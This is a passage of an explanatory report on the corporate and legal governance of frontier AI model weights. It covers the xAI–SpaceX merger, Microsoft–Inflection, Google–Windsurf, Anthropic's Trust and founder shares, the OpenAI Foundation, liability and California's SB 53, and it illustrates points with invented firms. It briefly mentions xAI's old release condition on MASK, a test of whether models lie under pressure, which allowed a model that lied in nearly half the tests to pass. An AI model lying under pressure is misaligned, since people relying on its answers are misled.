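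xAI gave up its public benefit status before the merger. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and quietly dropped the status in May 2024, 21 months before the merger. A year after dropping it, xAI still described itself to a court as a benefit corporation.

The safety policy did change, dropping two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The December 2025 framework (xAI, 2025) required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Under the framework that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026), the company promises to proceed only if it judges the risks "acceptable", which outsiders cannot easily check.

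But the old limits were weak. A model could lie in almost half the MASK tests and still pass, and xAI allowed for releasing a model despite a risk identified by a benchmark if the benefits outweighed that risk. The new framework is stronger in some other ways. It requires a full risk assessment at least once a year and a written security goal that covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers, whereas in December xAI had claimed only to be secure against non-state thieves. It also borrows terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, so EU rules may explain the changes better than the merger does.

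xAI presumably kept its filters and test sets, since the company survived, but it lost important staff. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure eight days after the merger, according to Nolan (2026), in *Half of xAI’s founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company*. The next day Musk reorganised the company around four products: Grok's chatbot and voice service, coding, video, and software run by AI agents. He told employees that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

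An anonymous former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. People who leave a company may exaggerate its faults, and Musk said some departures were part of the restructuring. Staff had begun leaving before the merger, so the merger probably did not cause xAI's safety problems, but there is little sign that it solved them.

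### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, was a public benefit corporation with about 70 employees. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $650 million, roughly $620 million for a nonexclusive licence to Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection kept its weights, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

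Most of Inflection's safety staff probably moved to Microsoft, because most of its employees did. Neither company has published the licence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covered safety tools such as classifiers, evaluation sets or red-team records. Engineers who moved would remember much of what they had learned, but they would need permission to use Inflection's documents.

Inflection kept its legal duty to balance profit with a public purpose, and Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, did not take on that duty by hiring Inflection's staff. Both companies had already signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments in July 2023. In May 2024, two months after losing most of its employees, Inflection also signed an international pledge to publish a framework for managing severe risks, but it does not appear to have published one.

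### Google and Windsurf

Windsurf made an AI coding tool and some models of its own. OpenAI planned to buy it for about $3 billion in 2025, but the deal collapsed in July. One reported obstacle was Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which might have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology too. A partner's licence can therefore deter companies the developer wants to buy, as well as the developer's own potential buyers.

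Google then agreed to pay about $2.4 billion for a nonexclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology, and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, along with his co-founder Douglas Chen and a group of researchers. Three days later Cognition, another AI company, announced that it was buying the rest of Windsurf, including its intellectual property, its brand and most of its staff. Cognition therefore owns technology that Google may also use, and neither company has to follow the other's safety policy when using it.

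None of the three companies announced what would happen to safety staff or tools. This mattered less than it would have at a frontier developer, because customers mostly used Windsurf with other companies' models, whose developers had their own safeguards. If Windsurf's own model had been among the most capable in the world, splitting the company could have left Google with the people who understood the model's weaknesses and Cognition with the records of those weaknesses.

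### Contracts that a sale can trigger

A change-of-control clause lets the other party end a contract, demand repayment or refuse consent if a company changes owner. xAI's lenders had such clauses, but its merger with SpaceX did not trigger them. An analyst at the research firm CreditSights told Reuters that the debt terms exempted a "permitted holder", which included Musk and his affiliates. The lenders also had little reason to object, because xAI's 12.5% notes rose from 107 cents on the dollar before news of the deal to 113.5 cents after it, as investors expected SpaceX's money to make repayment more likely.

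This exemption would be a mistake in a safety contract. If Ostrey's agreement with Harrow exempted sales between companies with the same owner, Harrow's controlling shareholder could move the model into another of his businesses, with different managers and no safety team, without asking Ostrey. A licence-and-hire deal might not trigger the clause, because Harrow would still have the same shareholders. Ostrey would need a term that also covered licences of the weights and the departure of most of the safety staff.

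### Merger control

Competition authorities can block a deal that substantially reduces competition. In the United States, companies generally have to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of large acquisitions, normally those above about $134 million in 2026, and wait about 30 days before completing them. The requirement covers purchases of shares and assets, which may include an exclusive licence but usually not a nonexclusive licence or the hiring of a company's staff. The agencies can still investigate a deal that nobody had to report, but they may only learn about it from the press after the staff have moved.

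European authorities decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection was in substance a merger, but none of them stopped it:

- The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the staff and the licence together amounted to a business. It cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter much.
- The European Commission also considered the deal a merger. Inflection's European sales were too small for an ordinary review, and the Commission dropped the case after the EU's highest court limited its power to take small deals that national authorities referred to it.
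- Germany's competition authority agreed in November 2024 that such a deal could be a merger, but Inflection did too little business in Germany for German law to apply.

The FTC reportedly opened an investigation in 2024 into whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid review, but has not announced any action over it. In January 2026 its chairman said the agency would examine such deals more closely. The deals had become much larger by then. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a smaller chip company, and hire its leaders.

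Even a thorough merger review is a poor safety check, because competition authorities look at prices, quality and innovation. If Marlow and Harrow did not compete, an authority would have little reason to object to Marlow closing Harrow's safety team. A review could also increase the risk, because authorities sometimes approve a merger on condition that the buyer sells or licenses technology to a competitor. If that technology were the weights, one more company would have a copy.

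### Foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review foreign purchases of American companies, whether solvent or bankrupt, and some smaller investments in companies with sensitive technology or data. It can attach conditions, such as keeping the foreign owner's staff away from certain systems. The president can block a purchase or, after the deal closes, order the buyer to sell. A foreign company that only licenses the weights may fall outside the committee's powers, although export controls could still stop the developer from sending it the weights.

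China has used this kind of power against a company based outside the country. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Singapore-based company with Chinese founders, for about $2 billion. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks for its user, and built it largely on other companies' models. On 27 April 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), which reports that the commission's one-line statement did not name Meta.

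Manus's incorporation in Singapore did not protect the deal. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the commission referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, and gave no reasons. KSL's *China orders Meta to unwind $2B purchase of AI startup Manus* reports that Manus's executives also faced travel bans. A developer's country of incorporation may therefore matter less than where its founders, researchers and technology come from, at least to a government with power over those people.

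Reversing the deal was difficult because Meta had already built Manus's technology into its products (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Lawyers also had to work out which assets of Manus, a Singapore company, were Chinese (The Next Web, *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*). In August Manus announced that it would soon be independent again. It had to delete data that some users had generated since the acquisition (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*).

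Unwinding the sale of a frontier developer would be harder, because a government's order, like a court order undoing a transfer of weights, would not remove every copy or successor model. Regulators worried about weights therefore have good reason to act before the deal closes, or at least to forbid the buyer to copy the weights until they finish their review.

### Does a richer owner make a model safer?

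One argument for acquisitions is that a richer owner can pay for the guards, isolated networks and safety researchers that a struggling developer might cut, and makes a bankruptcy sale less likely. When SpaceX bought xAI, xAI had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). SpaceX earned about $8 billion a year, according to IFR, a financial news service. SpaceX also launches satellites for the US military, so it has experience of protecting secrets from foreign governments.

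SpaceX reported $7.7 billion of capital spending on AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $12.7 billion in all of 2025. Capital spending pays for things like data centres and chips. The company did not report how much it spent on guarding weights or testing models. An owner that can afford better security may buy more computing power instead.

Critics of acquisitions answer that staff accepted jobs, and the public accepted risks, because of promises that a new owner can drop. Employees can resign in protest, but that leaves fewer people to object next time. Investors may also lack important information. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that a shareholder group complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX's filing did not mention the departures of xAI's co-founders. In a separate letter, former OpenAI employees warned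 investors of "unpriced risks" from xAI's safety record, according to the advocacy group Encode.

The SpaceX-xAI deal is a weak test of either view, because Musk ran both companies before and after it. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 is a better one. Google gave DeepMind money and computing power that the lab would have struggled to raise alone. DeepMind's founders also reportedly obtained promises of an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Google never published the board's membership. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

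A rich owner can do a lot to protect weights from thieves and creditors, but it also depends less on the lenders, customers and investors who might otherwise hold it to a promise. The seller has the most influence before it signs, when it can still refuse the money. DeepMind's founders used that influence, but they settled for promises that nobody outside Google could enforce.

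## Can a trust, a foundation or a charter control what is done with the weights?

Trusts, foundations and charters mostly determine who makes decisions about the weights, and only occasionally restrict what those people can decide. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors but has no known veto over a sale of Claude's weights. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has a more direct power, since it can stop the release of a model, but that power may not cover a sale or a licence. Two earlier attempts to put a mission above commercial interests, at OpenAI in 2023 and at DeepMind, failed.

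### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic, PBC and OpenAI Group PBC are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit with other interests, including a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic adopted this corporate form before adding the Trust, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

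The balancing duty gives directors more freedom than it takes away. A director meets it by making an informed decision that involves no personal conflict of interest and that a person of ordinary, sound judgment might approve. If the invented Harrow Group were a public benefit corporation, its directors could refuse a profitable licence because the customer had poor security, but they could probably also grant it because the revenue would pay for safety research. The freedom matters most when the company is for sale. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must generally seek the best price, while those of a solvent public benefit corporation can probably accept less from a more careful buyer.

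Very few people can enforce the duty. Under the Delaware statute, directors owe the public no duty based on its interest in the public benefit, so a safety group cannot sue over a careless sale of weights. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, but only if they together own at least 2% of its shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth, whichever is less. When Anthropic was private, 2% would have cost billions of dollars. At the offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares are enough, so going public made such a suit much easier to bring. But those shareholders need not care about safety, and some might complain that the directors cared about it too much.

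A public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Delaware does not require it to publish the report or to have anyone check it.

A company can drop its public benefit corporation status fairly easily. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote, but since 2020 it has applied the ordinary rule for charter changes, under which the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the votes approve it. A company's charter can set a stricter requirement.

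### Anthropic's Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one Class T share, which pays nothing and has no vote on ordinary matters. But the share lets the trust elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of Anthropic's board.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), sets out who had chosen each director on the board shortly before the public offering. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had filled three of its four seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May.

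For about five months, that vacancy left the board with three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, so the Trust lost its majority. The charter normally let the chief executive break a tie, which would have given Dario Amodei the deciding vote if the board had split along those lines. The Trust has also been slow to fill its own seats, leaving two trustee positions open for months in 2024.

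The design provides for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Anthropic said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it had tried to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, by the newsletter Popular AI (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that they cannot dismiss the chief executive either, although the directors they choose can. Those directors owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders, so they may refuse to do what the trustees want, in which case the trustees' remedy is to replace them.

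One of the Trust's rights does concern the weights. Under the charter in force in October 2026, Anthropic had to notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. Loops presumes that the purpose was to let the Trust act through its directors. The Trust had no veto under this right, and how useful the notice was would depend on how early it came. An earlier version of the charter gave the Trust five days to intervene in a transfer of most of the voting shares. In that time the trustees might have to understand a complicated deal, find willing new directors and get them to a board meeting. Anthropic was about to amend the charter again for the public offering, so the right to notice of a model transfer may have changed.

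### The founders' share

Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to a report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The other six founders have similar stakes. The shareholdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. With one vote per share, outside investors could easily have outvoted the founders.

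The Legal 500 found no founder share in the first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which left control with the Trust. In a later draft, Anthropic's lawyers added a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Founder LLC, a company to which all seven founders belong, holds the share.

According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the final prospectus describes how the founders vote the Class F share. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides, although some decisions need more. If the founders cannot agree, the Class F share generally follows the votes of the Class A shareholders. So Dario Amodei does not control the share alone, and a split among the founders would give the public shareholders real influence.

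The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes the share back for nothing after a further 450 days, or about 18 months in total. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, which discussed the earlier, preliminary prospectus, put the delay at about three years. The share can also end in other ways, for example if Founder LLC dissolves.

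Class A shareholders would then decide general matters and elect the directors outside the Trust's control. But they could not quickly replace the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, an old defence against hostile takeovers. The Trust would keep its Class T share. If that share ever passed to someone with no interest in the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, though only shareholders could sue them if they didn't.

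### The votes needed to merge, sell or change the Trust

Delaware has default rules for the largest decisions, and a charter can make them stricter. A merger, a sale of substantially all the company's assets or a change to its charter normally takes two steps:

1. The board approves it.
2. Holders of a majority of all the votes approve it.

At Anthropic, the directors chosen by the Trust can block the first step if all four seats are filled and they agree. The founders can complete the second step alone, because 50.1% of the votes is a majority. Neither group can ordinarily sell the company without the other, and public shareholders cannot force or stop a sale. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder.

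Many decisions about weights need only the first step, or neither. Delaware does not require a shareholder vote before a company pledges its assets, so the board alone can give a bank a lien on the weights. A nonexclusive licence would not usually count as a sale of substantially all the assets, even if it gave a partner a full copy of the weights. Managers often have authority to sign hosting contracts themselves. The founders' 50.1% therefore gives them little direct control over these decisions, although four of their colleagues on the board could exercise that control.

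Changing the Trust's own rights is harder. When a charter amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, Delaware law gives that class a separate vote, and the Trust holds all the Class T stock. A merger can sometimes avoid this vote, because Delaware courts have held that a class's right to vote on amendments does not automatically apply when a merger removes the shares. An earlier version of Anthropic's charter also required at least 75% of the board to approve changes to the Trust's powers. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so any two could block a change. Loops found that under the charter of September 2026, converting the Class T share into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes.

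But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Loops did not find this power in the charter and inferred that it must be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public when he wrote in October 2026. A second unpublished contract, the voting agreement, might also have limited which directors the Trust could choose.

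Class E shares may now be important to any override. Anthropic gives them to employees other than the founders. They have no economic value and vote only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. An employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. Class E ends when Class F does. Thezvi concludes from the preliminary prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

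### Is Anthropic's design a good one?

Anthropic defends the design by arguing that investors alone should not make decisions about powerful AI, because those decisions can affect people far beyond the company. It told investors that it might delay or give up business for the sake of its public benefit purpose, even if this hurt the share price. Shareholders would probably replace an ordinary board that did this too often, but Anthropic's shareholders cannot replace theirs. The company also argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Standard. If both arguments are right, the Trust guards against founders who neglect the public, and the founders' share guards against investors who want the company to abandon its caution.

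Critics reply that the Trust cannot guard against the founders if the founders can override it. The Los Angeles Times column says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety. Thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a competent governance body but not an AI safety body. The directors the Trust had chosen by October 2026 ran large organisations, and none was known mainly for work on AI safety. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

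If the founders wanted to license Claude's weights to a partner whose security the trustees thought was poor, the trustees could remove the Class T directors who supported the licence and elect others. The new directors could then vote the licence down and perhaps dismiss Dario Amodei. The founders could not remove the new directors or get an ordinary charter amendment past them. They could, however, ask employees to help them change the Trust's powers, and the outcome would then depend on whether the employees agreed.

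That is a better check than the founders acting alone. Staff will not keep the money from shares they have pledged to charity, so they should be less eager for a quick profit. But the founders hired them, manage them and can talk to them every day, while most employees have probably never met a trustee. In a dispute the staff would probably back the founders unless the danger were obvious.

Because the Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on that committee. The Trust was meant to make the board more independent, but its power to elect directors has allowed an executive to help choose board candidates.

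### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI Group after the 2025 reorganisation, but its control comes from special shares that let it appoint every director of the company and remove any of them. Anthropic's Trust chooses only a majority of Anthropic's directors.

OpenAI had planned a weaker arrangement. In December 2024 it proposed that the nonprofit give up control and become a well-funded charity with a large shareholding. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop this. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The two officials agreed not to oppose the final reorganisation, on terms that included the following:

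- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh it against shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require changes or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
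- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, whose meetings he can observe.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, must not be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first term is stricter than Delaware's balancing duty. On paper, it bars OpenAI Group's directors from weighing safety against profit, which Anthropic's directors may do. In practice, safety decisions may be hard to separate from commercial ones. If OpenAI's directors chose a cheaper host for its weights, they would probably call that a business decision, even though it would affect the risk of theft.

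The main weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. At the time of the reorganisation, every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of the company, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the people overseeing the company's decisions for the Foundation would therefore share responsibility for those decisions as company directors. Two separate directors can object and ask awkward questions, but the rest of the board can outvote them.

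The committee's power to halt a release is the clearest direct control over a model at either company, but it may not cover every use of the weights. A partner can have a copy before a model is released, as Microsoft did with some of OpenAI's earlier models. The committee's oversight of security and development may let it object to such a transfer, but the published terms do not mention transfers. They also give the committee no separate right to block a sale of the company or a lien on its assets.

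### Charity law and what the nonprofit built

The original OpenAI nonprofit committed in its founding certificate to developing AI technology for the benefit of the public and not for anyone's private gain. Under charity law, the directors of such an organisation must use its property for its stated purpose and cannot give it away to insiders or investors.

A charity's assets include its intellectual property, so the weights and code created by the staff of OpenAI's nonprofit belonged to the charity. But a charity may sell or license what it owns, even to a company it has set up, as long as it receives fair value and uses the proceeds for its charitable purpose. Charity law therefore protects the value of the weights more than it restricts who holds them. OpenAI later moved most of its work into its for-profit subsidiary and used investors' money to build new models there. Because the subsidiary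 built GPT-4, for example, the charity's claim to that model came mainly from its control of the subsidiary and its stake in it.

The harder question in 2025 was what the nonprofit's control was worth. A group of former employees and legal scholars argued in an open letter that no payment could make up for losing it, because a charity with money but no control could not stop an unsafe model. Elon Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets that February, and its directors refused. They did not have to sell to the highest bidder, but the offer made it hard for them to accept a low valuation from OpenAI's own investors. The attorneys general seem to have partly agreed with the letter, since their terms protect control as well as money.

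Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had given it about $38 million, sued in federal court in August 2024, alleging that Altman and others had used a charity for private enrichment. Usually only an attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose, so a donor needs some further ground to sue, such as a condition attached to the gift. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's reorganisation while the case continued.

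Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026. In May the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. Musk said he would appeal. The ruling removed the most serious legal threat to OpenAI's new structure but did not settle whether OpenAI had misused charitable property. The ruling also leaves enforcement mostly to two elected officials, who have many other charities to supervise and whose successors may care less about AI.

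### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had complete legal control of the company in 2023. Investors had no votes, and several directors had no financial stake. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them, and nobody had a legal right to overrule their decision.

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman still had to reinstate him within five days. Microsoft offered the staff jobs, and almost all of them threatened to leave. Employees also stood to lose money, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and neither could calm the staff. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter against it. Three of the four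 directors lost their seats when Altman returned.

OpenAI's board's control of the weights did not help it. The board could lawfully have ordered the files locked, but it would have needed employees to carry out the order. It also could not have kept the technology from Microsoft, which had a license to it and which the company's staff were about to join. According to the employees' letter, the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, but destroying the company would not have destroyed the models on Microsoft's machines.

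The crisis is weaker evidence of what would happen in a real safety emergency. The directors gave the public and the staff almost no explanation, so employees had little reason to take their side. A law firm's later review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. A board that had prepared its case and could point to a specific dangerous model might keep enough of the staff to survive. It would still have to persuade people whose shares would lose value if they agreed with it.

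Anthropic's Trust would start from a slightly better position, because Anthropic has not announced any licence that would let a partner continue without the company. But Anthropic's employees own very valuable shares, and Class E may give them a formal vote in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's employees could influence only by threatening to leave.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders tried to regain control of the company after selling it to Google. From about 2015 they discussed a new legal structure with Google, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. According to press reports, one of their ideas resembled a nonprofit without shareholders. DeepMind's managers told staff to expect more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

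Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, so it could block any change without breaking a contract or winning a vote. It also funded DeepMind, which lost about £477 million in 2019. That same year, Google's group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Google reportedly saw little reason to give up control of a company it had spent so much on.

The side that could keep working with the models won both DeepMind's dispute with Google and the 2023 dispute between OpenAI's staff and its board. If DeepMind's founders had resigned, the weights, code and computers would have stayed with Google. OpenAI's staff had a stronger threat because Microsoft could have put them back to work on the same models.

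Independence might also have changed less than DeepMind's founders hoped. A separate DeepMind would still have needed billions of dollars of computing, and Google was the obvious supplier. Google would probably have asked for a licence to DeepMind's models in return, much as Microsoft did with OpenAI.

### Who could stop a transfer of the weights?

The table compares what each outside body or group of shareholders could do if the managers of Anthropic or OpenAI decided to give a business partner a full copy of their newest model.

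| Who | Power over the weights themselves | Power over the people who decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | Advance notice of some transfers, under the October 2026 charter | Elects and removes most directors |
| Anthropic's founders, through Class F | A vote only if the deal amounts to a merger or a sale of nearly everything | Elect the other directors |
| Anthropic's employees, through Class E | None known | May help the founders overrule the Trust |
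| OpenAI Foundation's board | No separate veto over a licence | Appoints and removes all the company's directors |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Can halt a release and require safety measures; unclear for a private transfer | None |
| Delaware and California attorneys general | Can ask a court to stop a breach of charity law or of OpenAI's undertakings | None directly |
| Shareholders above Delaware's threshold | Can sue over a failure to balance, with a small chance of success | At Anthropic, vote for some directors but cannot outvote the founders; at OpenAI, none apart from the Foundation |

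All of these powers depend on learning about a transfer in time to stop it. Engineers can copy a file in under an hour, but the trustees need days to replace a director, and a court may need weeks. None of the bodies in the table is known to hold an encryption key, so none could physically prevent the copying. Managers who expected opposition could also describe the transfer as routine hosting. The Trust's right to advance notice is therefore more useful than it looks, provided the charter defines a transfer broadly enough to include one described as hosting.

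The Trust or the Foundation can also lose its power to choose directors if the company fails. In a Chapter 11 bankruptcy, shareholders normally keep the right to elect directors unless a judge finds a clear abuse, so either body could at first keep choosing them. But the directors would have to act for the bankruptcy estate, and a reorganisation plan can cancel every existing share, including the Class T share and the Foundation's special shares.

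## Do legal duties reach the rest of the group and the next owner?

Legal duties usually do not reach the rest of the group or the next owner. The frontier AI laws of California and New York impose duties on the company that trained a model, so a company that only owns, buys or seizes the weights may have no duties under them. European law depends more on who puts the model on the market, so it is more likely to cover a new owner. Ordinary liability for harm has a similar gap, because a group can put a dangerous activity in a company that has little money to pay victims.

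### Putting the risk in a company with few assets

Suppose the invented company Harrow Labs sells access to Harrow's model, pays most of its revenue to its sister company Harrow Models as a licence fee, and has $1 billion in assets. Someone uses the model to shut down a region's electricity supply. A court finds that Harrow Labs was negligent and owes the victims $20 billion. They can take the $1 billion, but limited liability ordinarily means the parent company, Harrow Group, does not have to pay the rest. The victims cannot take the model's weights either, because Harrow Models owns them.

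Taxi owners used the same method decades ago. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a cab had injured a pedestrian in New York. According to his complaint, the cab's owner had divided his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that this division alone did not make the owner personally liable.

Making shareholders pay a company's debts is known as piercing the corporate veil. Courts are most willing to do it when the owners have mixed the company's money with their own, ignored its separate records, moved its assets out to avoid a claim or used it for fraud. Giving the company too little capital counts against the owners but is rarely enough alone. Delaware courts are especially reluctant to do it and generally look for fraud or a similar injustice. A group that keeps separate accounts and charges a fair price for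 its internal licence will therefore usually keep its protection.

The victims might do better to sue the parent for its own conduct. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent is directly liable for pollution at its subsidiary's plant if the parent itself ran the plant. Similarly, if Harrow Group's executives ordered Harrow Labs to switch off a misuse classifier, the victims could argue that Harrow Group was negligent. Unfortunately, this rule also gives a parent that wants to avoid liability a reason to stay out of its subsidiary's safety decisions.

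### Why a developer that cannot pay takes less care

A company is "judgment-proof" if it could not fully compensate the people it might harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that such a company takes too little care because it would pay less than the full cost of the harm.

Suppose the electricity disaster has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and a $50 million safeguard would prevent it. The expected harm is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, so the safeguard is well worth its cost. But Harrow Labs can lose only its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million. It would do better without the safeguard on financial grounds alone.

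According to Trout, studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of this effect and some evidence that compulsory insurance reduces it. In theory, a company with few assets might sometimes take more care, because the money it spends on prevention would otherwise go to victims. Trout says this matters little for rare catastrophes.

Trout assessed which AI developers were judgment-proof by asking whether each could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. He used figures from mid-2025, and the developers' finances have changed a lot since then.

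| Developer | Trout's view in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably could not pay, unless investors gave it more money | Could pay from the roughly $239 billion it had after its public offering, before later spending |
| OpenAI | Unclear; it would probably need to raise money | Still depends on investors; $20 billion is about five months of its expected cash use |
| xAI | More able to pay than other startups, because of Elon Musk's wealth and its supercomputer | Its parent, SpaceX, could pay but does not have to |
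| Google and Meta | Could pay | Could pay out of a single year's profit |

Anthropic has changed the most. xAI was in a similar position in 2025. It depended on Musk, who did not have to pay its debts either. The table also shows the whole group's money in most cases, but victims may have a claim against only one company in the group.

The $20 billion test measures what insurers can cover, but a catastrophe could cost far more. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an AI model helped someone start a comparable pandemic, no developer could compensate the victims. Existing insurance would probably not help much either. Trout thinks current policies almost certainly exclude some disasters, including failures of critical infrastructure.

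Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks they worry more about losing the race to build the most capable AI. If so, making the whole group liable would improve its incentives only somewhat, but would still help victims get paid.

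### California's SB 53

Safety statutes can require precautions before anyone is hurt. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law does not impose downstream liability on developers, so victims must still rely on ordinary law.

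The law covers a "frontier developer", meaning one that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model (DLA Piper, 2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. If Harrow Labs earns $100 million and the rest of the group earns $450 million, Harrow Labs is a large frontier developer because their revenues are combined. Harrow cannot avoid this classification by moving its training to a subsidiary with no customers. But affiliates count only towards the revenue total, so if Harrow Labs trains the model and Harrow Models owns it, the duty to write and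 follow a framework falls on Harrow Labs.

The framework must also describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). This probably includes the weights of a model that customers can use only through an API, since the developer has released access but not the weights. The developer chooses the level of security. The law does not restrict a sale that the developer's directors have approved.

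SB 53 has no rule for a new owner. If the invented cloud company Marlow buys all the shares in Harrow Group, Harrow Labs keeps its duties because it is still the company that trained the model. If Marlow buys only the weights and has never trained a frontier model, it does not meet the definition of a frontier developer. Harrow Labs would still meet it, because it "has trained" a frontier model, but it would no longer control that model.

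### New York's lost rule for buyers

The New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, the 2025 bill that became the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, once included a rule for model transfers. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none for itself, "the receiving person shall be considered the large developer" and would take on the developer's duties.

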